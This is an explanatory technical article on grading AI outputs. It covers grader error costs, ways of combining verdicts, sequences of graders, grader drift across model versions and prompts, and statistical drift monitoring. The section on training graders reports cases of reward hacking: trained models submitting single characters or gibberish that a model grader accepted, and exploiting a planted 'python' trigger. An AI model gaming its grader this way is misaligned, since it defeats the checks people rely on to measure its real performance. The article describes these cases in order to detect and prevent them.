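| Grader | Faulty summaries passed | Sound summaries failed | Accuracy | Average cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
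| Lenient | 30% | 2% | 95.2% | $15.09 |
| Strict | 5% | 20% | 81.5% | $3.40 |

The strict grader makes almost four times as many mistakes as the lenient one, but its mistakes cost the shop less than a quarter as much in total. These costs would not matter in a comparison between two systems, where nobody acts on individual verdicts, so the lenient grader would usually be the better choice there.

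### The score sheet

A score sheet should keep the verdict on each requirement separate, because a single total doesn't show what needs fixing. The lawyer can read every summary that comes with a valid record when there are only 20 trials, but with thousands, the lawyer would read a random sample and the shop would apply the corrections from the previous section. Suppose the results are as follows.

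| Trials | Valid format | Correct fields | Unsupported claims | Clear | Legally adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 12 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 11 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 12 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 12 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 12 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | – | – | – | – |

An output with an invalid format has to stay in the total, because leaving it out can greatly inflate accuracy. Ferguson and colleagues found that, across all their documents, the models got 4.6% of fields right when unusable outputs counted as failures and 72.9% when only valid records counted. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid records, 80.4%, but it produced a valid record for only 13 of 35 documents, and most of those were credit agreements, the easiest kind.

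In the shop's results, 12 of the 20 outputs have no fault, a success rate of 60%. The 95% interval is about 39% to 78%. It applies only to this contract, because another might have a badly scanned page or an unusual renewal clause.

### Gates and weighted sums

Anthropic lists three ways to combine verdicts. With *all must pass*, an output fails if it fails any requirement. A *weighted sum* adds points for each requirement and may compare the total with a pass mark. A *hybrid* makes some requirements mandatory and uses points for the others.

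Suppose the shop gives 40 points for field values, 20 each for supported claims and legal adequacy, and 10 each for format and clarity. An output loses a twelfth of the 40 points for each wrong field, and an invalid format scores zero. In the hybrid, every requirement except clarity is a gate.

| Outputs | All must pass | Weighted score | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with no fault | Pass | 100 | Pass |
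| 2 with a wrong notice period in the record | Fail | 96.7 | Fail |
| 2 with an unsupported claim | Fail | 80 | Fail |
| 1 with an unclear summary | Fail | 90 | Pass |
| 2 with automatic renewal missing from the summary | Fail | 80 | Fail |
| 1 with an invalid format | Fail | 0 | Fail |
| Overall | 60% pass | 90.2 on average | 65% pass |

With a pass mark of 80, the weighted sum would pass 95% of these outputs. It also ranks a record with the wrong notice period above an unclear summary, even though the wrong period could tie the shop to the supplier for another year. Points earned elsewhere can make up for a serious fault, so weighted sums are unsuitable for deciding which outputs to use.

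Weighted scores work better for tracking progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. If a new version of the shop's system raised the typical record from 8 correct fields to 11, the weighted score would rise, but the share of outputs passing every gate might not change.

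Each gate also wrongly fails some good outputs, as FrontierCode's blockers do. If four independent graders each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, about 18.5% of good outputs fail (1 − 0.95⁴). To keep the total at 5%, each grader could wrongly reject only about 1.3% of them.

The 18.5% figure holds only if the graders' errors are independent. If all four rejected the same good outputs, only 5% of good outputs would fail, and if their errors never overlapped, 20% would. The errors of Kohli's nine models overlapped heavily. All nine were right on 29% of the sentence pairs, compared with about 3% expected from independent models with the same error rates. When errors overlap, fewer good outputs fail, but more bad ones can get past every grader.

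The shop's graders check different requirements, whereas Kohli's models all judged the same question, so the graders' errors probably overlap less. But if the field check misses a wrong notice period, the clarity grader won't catch it. With four gates for different requirements, false fails therefore accumulate, while each requirement is still checked only once.

### Sequences

In a *sequence*, a second grader checks only some of the outputs. It can review the ones that the first grader rejected and rescue the good ones. Let *t*₁ and *f*₁ be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the first grader passes, and let *t*₂ and *f*₂ be the same shares for the second grader, measured on the outputs it receives. The sequence then has

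true-pass rate = *t*₁ + (1 − *t*₁) × *t*₂

false-pass rate = *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂.

Suppose a rule passes 86% of correct outputs and 0.5% of wrong ones, and a model grader then checks the outputs the rule rejected, passing half of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they pass 93% of correct outputs and about 5.5% of wrong ones. The second grader can only add passes, so this sequence works best when the first rarely accepts wrong outputs. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong code, so the second grader should instead review the outputs that passed the tests.

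The shop checks the supplier's name by exact matching, then sends any mismatches to a model grader. Suppose exact matching rejects six of the 12 otherwise correct records because they say "Ltd" instead of "Limited", and the model grader accepts all six. The model grader would then raise the success rate from 30% to 60%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this arrangement on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample (kappa 0.93). The mathematical checkers had a precision above 99%, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct, and an average recall (the share of correct answers accepted) of 86% to 93%. These are the figures from Gupta and Joshi given in the section on code checks. The 86% that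 Huang and colleagues emphasise matches the simplest of the three checkers, which mostly compares text. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, reached 92% and 93%.

The sequence used Math-Verify, the best of the three, so the improvement starts from 93%. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The small general model is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and General-Verifier is a model of the same size that Ma and colleagues trained to compare answers.

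| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Small general model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Math-Verify, then small general model | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Adding the small general model after the rules raised recall by about three points and lowered precision by 1.5 points. The sequence had higher recall than either grader alone, because the model sometimes overanalyzed and rejected correct, easy answers that the rules accepted. About a third of the answers that the rules rejected and the model accepted were wrong, a much higher share than among those the rules accepted. There were too few of these answers to reduce overall precision much.

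Xu and colleagues' TinyV, mentioned in the section on code checks, is another model that reviews only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that using it during training raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points but made each training step 6% slower. TinyV's false-pass rate is unreported.

The second stage can also account for most of the accepted answers. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to physics problems from textbooks and international olympiads with rules first and then a language model. In one test with 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B to olympiad questions, the rules accepted 739. DeepSeek V4 Flash then reviewed the other 5,981 and accepted 1,753. The rules therefore accounted for 29.65% of the 2,492 accepted answers.

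Chen and colleagues describe this as a precision of 1 and a recall of 29.65%, but they assumed the precision. The language model never reviewed the answers that the rules had accepted. They also calculated recall as if all of the model's acceptances were correct. If half of them were wrong, the rules' recall would be about 46%, which is still low. The rules mostly missed equivalent equations, different names for the same constant, numbers within tolerance and short phrases. On multiple-choice and true/false questions, the two stages agreed almost perfectly.

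In StudyBench, the rules alone would give Qwen3-8B a success rate of 11%, and the full sequence gives it 37%, so the score depends mainly on the language model used as the second grader. In Huang and colleagues' test, the rules accepted almost all the answers that the sequence accepted, so a weak second grader could distort the results only slightly. A team using a sequence should therefore record which stage accepted each output and have people label a random sample from each stage.

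The best second grader depends on whether it is worse to reject correct answers or to accept wrong ones. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on about 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics questions. In one test on mathematics, the graders read full responses and returned only a brief verdict. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained for grading, was right 83% of the time but recognised only 54% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, was right 78% of the time and recognised 92% of correct answers. As a second grader, the general model would accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

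### Graders used in training

The same graders can be used for reporting and training, but they need stricter checking when used for training. When a grader scores a finished system, the grader's mistakes distort the result without changing the system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training program makes outputs that pass more likely. A false pass therefore rewards the model for a wrong output. If the model can reproduce whatever caused the false pass, it will do so more and more often, and the grader's error rate measured before training will no longer apply.

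Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's effect on training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning, in theory by the same factor, *t* − *f*, that shrinks differences between reported scores. When Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of questions, one model's final score on a mathematics benchmark fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%, although a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

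Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this grader ended with a true success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem with a grader that nobody had sabotaged. They trained the small general model from their sequence to grade more accurately, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers the rules had rejected. They then used each version in a sequence to train another model.

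| Grader used in training | Best average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the original small model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the more accurate version | 55.6 |

After about 450 training steps with the more accurate version, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o rated the same model's answers lower. The model had learned to submit a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

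The rules offered no protection, because every answer they rejected went on to the model grader, which was easier to fool. Chen and colleagues avoid this risk by using only the rules for training and adding the language model for the leaderboard. But the model being trained then gets no reward for about 70% of the answers the full sequence would accept.

Where rules have low recall, Huang and colleagues instead recommend a sequence, preferably with a model grader that returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. One such grader, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. In separate tests with deliberately bad answers, such as empty symbols and text asserting that the answer was correct, it accepted about 1% or less of most kinds. The original small model accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, even though Huang and colleagues had seen no exploitation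 when they trained with it. They suspect the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw, so a stronger one might find it.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted grader's scores beside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted scores stall or fall, the model is probably exploiting the training grader.

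If the shop's supplier used the score sheet to train the contract system, the field values would be the safest reward, because a program can compare most of them with the reference record. The supplier would need to test the clarity grader on empty summaries, meaningless text and summaries that include praise for their own clarity. The lawyer's verdicts would be too slow for training, but they could show whether the summaries were improving as rewards rose.

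A milder form of the problem occurs without any training. If a team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it may choose a prompt whose outputs happen to trigger false passes. The team could check how much of that prompt's lead is real by having people or a different grader score new outputs from it.

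## How a grader changes over time

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent every month, and the pass rate falls from 61% in May to 55% in June. The agent may have become worse, but the grader may also have become stricter.

### What counts as drift

*Grader drift* is a change over time in the scores a grader gives to identical outputs. Let *E_t*(*x*) be the average score the grader would give output *x* if it graded *x* many times at time *t*. For pass/fail verdicts, this is the chance of a pass. The drift on *x* between May and June is

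*E*_June(*x*) − *E*_May(*x*).

Random wavering is the spread of individual verdicts around that average at one time. If a grader has a 70% chance of passing a reply in both May and June, a pass in May and a fail in June reflect only random wavering. If the chance falls to 50% in June, the grader has drifted, although one verdict from each month isn't enough to show it. The definition of drift applies to each output separately because a rise for one output and a fall for another can cancel in an overall average.

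Other instruments drift too. JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement, in its entry *instrumental drift*, defines drift as a continuous or incremental change in an instrument's readings caused by changes in the instrument itself, not in the thing being measured or any known outside influence. By that definition, an edited refund policy is an outside influence rather than drift, although it also makes old and new scores incomparable.

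The shop's score can also fall because the mix of customer requests changes. Suppose the agent passes 70% of refund requests and 40% of delivery complaints. If refunds make up 70% of the May test and delivery complaints the rest, the score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 61%. If refunds make up only half of the June test, the score falls to 55%, even though the agent and the grader are the same.

| Cause of the lower score | May's saved replies, regraded in June | June pass rate on refund requests |
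|---|---|---|
| Different mix of requests | 61% | 70% |
| Worse agent | 61% | Below 70% |
| Stricter grader | Below 61% | Below 70% |

Chance could also explain the fall. With 100 replies a month, the difference between two monthly scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 6-point fall is weak evidence of any change.

### What can move a grader

| Grader | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
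| Code check | Rule, software library, test environment | A library update changes how similar "Ltd" and "Limited" look |
| Source comparison | Source, search method, comparing model | The shop extends its payment time from five days to ten |
| Model grader | Model version, prompt, settings, output parser | The provider replaces the model behind a name |
| Human review | Reviewers, rubric, reviewers' own standards | A new employee fails replies that don't apologise |

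Fixing software versions prevents some of these changes. OpenAI ran its hosted Python graders in an environment dated 8 May 2025, with exact versions of 16 packages. The output parser also affects scores, because it determines what happens to a reply it can't read. OpenAI's model graders recorded a 0 whenever the grading model's reply wasn't a number, so a new model version that broke the format more often would have looked stricter.

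A team that pays for access to a model may not know when the model has changed. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, warns that hosted models can change behaviour even when the evaluator's code and prompts stay fixed. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation software, separates this risk from a gradual decline in scores caused by changes in incoming data or user behaviour. To estimate the effect of a silent model change, its developers used a change in prompt or response format that they considered similar in size. With OpenAI's o3 as the grader, the format change moved AUC (the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one) by about 0.04.

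A stricter prompt can cause drift, just as a new model can. Li created drift for an experiment by regrading outputs with a smaller model in one test, and by keeping the model but giving it a harsher prompt in another.

### OpenAI's hosted graders

Users of OpenAI's hosted graders have to make several of these changes at once. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform. Existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API shut down on 30 November. That is also the shutdown date for the graders used in those evaluations and for prompts stored on OpenAI's servers. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's data, has a separate timetable, and active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

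OpenAI is retiring its hosted evaluation service and recommends a tool called Promptfoo as the replacement. Under OpenAI's migration guide, developers recreate each evaluation by hand, so they can accidentally change the prompt, parser and settings. OpenAI is also retiring the only nine models that the hosted service allowed as graders.

| Permitted grader models | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 |
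| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

Until mid-January, a team that uses GPT-4.1 can therefore move its grader to Promptfoo without changing the model. It can also grade the same outputs with GPT-4.1 and its successor to measure how much the grades differ. After that, it would need a special arrangement with OpenAI to run GPT-4.1.

Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that if a company's release software still calls the closed service, the tests may not run and the software may approve the release anyway.

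### Three ways a new version can differ

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, reported what happens when a team replaces a model grader with the next version and keeps everything else. They describe a grader's score for an output as

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Here *z* is a list of the grader's assessments on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty, *w* contains the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new *b* moves the whole scale up or down. New weights can change which of two outputs scores higher. If *g* becomes nearly flat, very different outputs get the same score.

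The table shows each change for five replies from the refund agent, with a pass mark of 6.

| Reply | Old version | Scale shifts | Order changes | Scores stop discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Passing replies | C, D, E | B, C, D, E | A, C, E | All |

You can't tell from the average score how a grader has changed. The average rises by one point both when the scale shifts and when the scores no longer separate better outputs from worse ones, and it stays the same when the grader ranks the outputs differently.

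If only the scale has shifted, the shop can add a point to its old scores and compare them with new ones. If the order has changed, no adjustment works, because two replies with the same old score may get different new scores. The shop then has to regrade its old replies with the new version or keep grading with the old version. If the new version gives every reply a 7, the shop shouldn't use it for this job.

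### The version-change experiment

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They used openly available models so they could keep exact copies of each version. The models graded research proposals derived from 348 machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' scores and confirmed flaws were available. Of these, 48 were anchors, a fixed set for checking graders, and included 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. The rest formed a wider pool, most of it chosen without regard to flaws.

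Zhang and Yang preregistered the study. Before each of six stages, they fixed the prompts, measures and analysis code, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the scores. They later added some analyses, which they label as exploratory.

The table gives each shift as a number of standard deviations of the scores. *Separation* is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

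| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |

*Qwen* mainly shifted its scale. Scores for individual proposals moved by different amounts, and a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of that variation. But most of the variation was probably wavering, since repeating the grading reproduced only about a quarter of it. A correction fitted to at least 40 proposals from the pool typically removed about three quarters or more of the average shift.

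Gemma's new version ordered the pool differently. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. These changes nearly cancel, and the 95% interval for the average shift on the pool includes zero. Gemma 4 probably looked stricter on the anchors because a quarter of them were chosen for their flaws.

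The new version of *Mistral* stopped distinguishing between proposals and gave 93% of the pool the same score. This is easy to miss in its average score, where the change looks like a moderate move towards leniency. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed anchors than in sound ones, which the old version had not done. The problem therefore seems to be in how it turns an assessment into a number.

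Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. The problem was also specific to the task. When the same models reviewed 48 short programs, half of which had bugs, Mistral 3.2 was again more lenient than 3.1 but separated good code from bad almost as well.

### Changes in the selected proposals

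A research group might use a grader to choose which proposals to pursue. Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals with the old and new versions of each model. Switching to the new version changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral.

The Mistral figure is weak evidence of how the grader's preferences changed. If 93% of proposals share a score, most of the selection must depend on how ties are broken. Choosing at random would replace 70% of the selected proposals on average. A follow-up analysis in the same study implies turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, so these percentages depend heavily on the details of the comparison.

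Some turnover occurs even without a new version. When the researchers ran the same version twice, the selection changed by 24% to 29% for the two Qwen versions, 11% to 24% for Gemma, and 3% to 38% for Mistral. Using these repeat runs as a baseline, the follow-up attributes 12 percentage points of turnover to the version change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma, and 14 for Mistral. A team that grades each output only once with each version would mistake much of the grader's run-to-run variation for drift.

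### Giving both versions the same facts

A new version might score proposals differently because it has more information about the subject, or because its training data included the original papers. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract about six neutral facts from each proposal. They added the facts to the prompts for both Qwen and both Gemma versions. As a control, they also tried adding general facts about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal.

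| Difference between versions | Proposal alone | With its own facts | With irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 more lenient | 0.24 more lenient | 0.15 more lenient |
| Gemma | 0.26 stricter | 0.23 stricter | 0.15 stricter |

The irrelevant facts narrowed the gap at least as much as the real ones, so the small improvement seems to come from having a list of facts in the prompt, not from what the list contains. Most of the gap remained even when the prompt included the real facts, which suggests that the versions evaluate the same information differently.

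This doesn't rule out every difference in knowledge. The facts were neutral by design and covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Short descriptions of flaws, which covered 29%, appeared to help in an exploratory analysis of Qwen and Gemma. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original. Nobody has yet tried evidence written by experts.

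The written justifications suggest that the two versions also detect different things in a proposal. A language model compared the old and new justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least one point. It rated the two assessments as essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the other cases, the new version usually cited different defects. No person checked these comparisons.

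### Upgrades on four datasets

Zhang and Yang's study measures how scores change, but a team also wants to know whether an upgrade makes its grader more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested two kinds of upgrade: larger versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

In three of the datasets, the grader picks the better of two answers. LLMBar has 419 pairs designed to mislead graders, PandaLM has 894 on a broad range of subjects, and the Chatbot Arena sample has 1,997. The fourth, Judge's Verdict, has 200 technical support answers, each of which the grader assigns to one of three levels. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

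| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best grader tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | MiMo V2 Pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen3 was clearly better than the smallest on two datasets. On the other two it scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also made 18 comparisons between each model and the next one up on the three sets of pairs. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was a reliable improvement, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax steps was a reliable improvement, even before the correction.

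Two versions of a grader can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each gets 14% of the pairs wrong, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 28% of the pairs. A MiniMax upgrade might therefore change many individual results without changing the grader's overall accuracy.

The better graders were less biased, but they still showed some bias. On LLMBar, reversing the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's.

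The study also shows how a parser can distort a comparison. In one experiment, pairs of models debated which answer was better, and the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points after it debated a stronger model. But the parser had counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and the logs don't record how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

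### Edits to prompts

Teams often edit prompts without thinking of the edit as a new version. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Yuchen Zhu tested edits to the prompts of both the grader and the system being graded.

The tested models had to write answers in three sections. The graders recorded a broken format in 8 of 48 gradings when the models' prompt stated this requirement, and in 34 when the prompt only implied it. The average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. This is a change in the system, not grader drift, because the outputs were different.

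Zhu then kept eight of Gemini's answers fixed and had ChatGPT grade them with three versions of the grading prompt.

| Grading prompt | Answers with a broken format | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| Version 1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| Version 2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

All of the change in scores here comes from the grader. Eight answers from one pairing of models can't show how often this happens, but they do show how far scores can move. A code check could have settled the question of format. Zhu advises teams to keep the grading prompt at one version and never to average scores from different versions.

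### Is a newer grader stricter or better?

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. Qwen's reliable shift towards leniency disproves it as a general rule. They also compared two pairs of commercial models on the same anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, with the average score falling from 5.96 to 5.25. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash, but Pro is a more capable model in the same series, not a later release. The new FACTS graders were stricter than the old ones, but their instructions had also changed.

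Zhang and Yang offer a plausible explanation for why the two models changed in different directions. The old Qwen scored sound proposals too low, so correcting this made the new one look lenient. The old Gemma scored flawed proposals too high, so correcting that made the new one look strict. A team therefore can't tell from a change in strictness whether a grader has got better or worse unless it knows which outputs are good.

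The belief that newer graders are better has more support, but it isn't reliable enough to act on without a test. Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek became better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse at this than GPT-5.4, Mistral lost most of its ability to do it, and the MiniMax releases brought no measurable gain in accuracy. These are too few model families to show how often upgrades help.

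Switching to a clearly better grader can still make old scores impossible to compare with new ones. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open models. It also reordered the proposals more than the new Qwen did. If the shop adopted a grader like this in June, it would get better verdicts, but it would have to regrade May's replies before comparing the two months.

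Switching providers is usually more disruptive than upgrading. Across the 12 possible replacements between the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, average scores moved by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang's short audit, described in the next section, has not yet been tested on such a replacement in real use.

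## Detecting grader drift

The fall in the shop's pass rate from 61% to 55% could come from a change in the agent or in the grader. Yang and colleagues call this problem *evaluator-replacement ambiguity* when it follows a switch to a new grader. The shop can resolve it by having the current grader rescore replies the agent wrote in May. Those replies haven't changed, so any difference in their scores comes from the grader.

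### Regrading a fixed set

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of outputs with human labels that don't change. Suppose the shop saved 80 replies in May, and its employees labelled 40 correct and 40 wrong. The grader scores all 80 replies in both months.

| Anchors | Passed in May | Passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| 40 correct replies | 38 (95%) | 34 (85%) |
| 40 wrong replies | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) |

The grader now rejects more correct replies. If 60% of the agent's new replies are still correct, the grader will pass 55% of all new replies (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10). The stricter grader can therefore account for the whole fall in the pass rate, and there is no sign that the agent got worse.

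Without the labels, the shop would know only that the grader passed 42 anchors in May and 38 in June, not whether the stricter grader was more accurate. It would also underestimate the effect on the agent's score, because the pass rate fell 5 points on the anchors but 6 points on the agent's replies, a larger share of which are correct.

Four changed verdicts are weak evidence of drift, though, because a grader that was always somewhat inconsistent could produce them too. To rule this out, the shop needs enough anchors and a test that accounts for chance.

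### What a good anchor set needs

The anchors should cover the full range of quality. If they are all average replies, they can't show that the grader has become harsher on poor ones. *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (tianpan.co, 2026), a software blog post, also recommends including borderline cases, because a small change in the grader flips those verdicts first.

Choosing anchors at random can leave out one kind of output. Zhang and Yang deliberately included both sound and flawed research proposals among their anchors. When they instead drew sets of eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the sets couldn't be used to compare sound proposals with flawed ones.

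The old grader's scores for the anchors should also be spread out. Gemma 3 gave all 48 anchors scores between 6 and 8. Converting old scores into new ones with a straight line fitted to half of those anchors made the mismatch on other proposals much worse.

The anchors should come from the same kind of task as the outputs being graded. As the previous section described, Mistral's new version stopped distinguishing between research proposals but still separated good code from bad. Anchors made up only of programs would have missed the problem.

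The team should keep the anchors secret and never use them to improve the grading prompt. If the anchors leak into a model's training data, a new version may learn the labels and look more accurate than it is. A team that sends its anchors to a provider every month should check that the contract forbids training on them.

The right number of anchors depends on the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of old and new model versions on essays marked from 0 to 1,000, and the average score changed by 19 to 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. In general, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many anchors.

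### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. That is acceptable for one check. But with 12 independent checks in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

A dashboard that repeats the test after every new observation is more likely to raise a false alarm than a single test is. Successive tests share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps growing for as long as the monitoring continues.

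Li tested a common method for detecting drift, which compares a grader's most recent anchor scores with its original ones every time a new score arrives. In simulated streams of about 240 anchor scores each, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The false alarm rate was 67% on a second dataset.

A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this trade-off to *change-point detection*, a branch of statistics used to find when a stream of data starts to behave differently. Li's test, published in June 2026, comes from related work and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

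### A running product of bets

Li's test treats monitoring as a series of bets that the grader has changed. All scores and labels run from 0 to 1.

1. *Regrade an anchor.* After every five new outputs, a program picks an anchor at random and the current grader scores it.
2. *Calculate the rescaled gap*, *g* = (grader's score − human label + 1) / 2. A gap of 0.5 means that the two agree, and a lower gap means that the grader is harsher than the human. The division by 2 halves every change, so a grader that lowers its scores by 0.10 lowers the gap by 0.05.
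3. *Subtract it from the baseline*, *q*, which is the original grader's average gap over the whole anchor set. A grader that has always been strict therefore doesn't cause an alarm.
4. *Place a bet.* To look for a harsher grader, the program starts with a product of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(*q* − *g*) after each anchor. The bet λ may depend only on earlier gaps, and it can't exceed 1 / (1 − *q*), because a larger bet could make the product negative. A second product, with *g* − *q* in place of *q* − *g*, looks for a more lenient grader.
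5. *Raise the alarm* when any product reaches 2*R*/α, where *R* is the number of criteria in the rubric and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm.

If the grader hasn't changed, its gaps average *q*, so each multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet. The product then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the team check the product after every anchor. Each criterion has two products, so dividing the accepted risk among all of them gives the threshold of 2*R*/α.

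Suppose the rubric has one criterion, α is 0.05 and the baseline is 0.5. The threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40, and the largest allowed bet is 2. If the grader becomes harsher and every gap falls by exactly 0.05, each anchor multiplies the product by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. The product is 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, so the alarm comes at anchor 39. With one anchor for every five outputs, the alarm comes 195 outputs after the change.

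Noise makes detection slower. Suppose the gaps alternate between 0.25 below the baseline and 0.15 above it, which still averages 0.05 below. With a bet of 2, the multipliers alternate between 1.5 and 0.7. Each pair of anchors multiplies the product by only 1.05, so the alarm comes at anchor 137.

A smaller bet works better here because it loses less on the unfavourable anchors. Li's program sets the bet to roughly the average of the past differences from the baseline, divided by the average of their squares. In this example that is about 1.18, which would trigger the alarm earlier, at anchor 109.

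### Blaming the system or the grader

A second monitor checks the agent's new outputs for a fall in quality. A cheap model scores every output, the main grader scores a sample, and the program combines the two sets of scores using a method similar to prediction-powered inference. This monitor also multiplies bets and has its own alarm.

A harsher grader lowers the scores of new outputs too, so it can set off both alarms, and the score alarm may go off first. Li's rule therefore requires waiting for a fixed number of outputs, called the *guard window*, before attributing the score alarm to the system.

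| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Anchor alarm only | Grader |
| Score alarm only | System |
| Both, with the anchor alarm first or within the guard window after the score alarm | Grader |
| Both, with the anchor alarm later than that | System |

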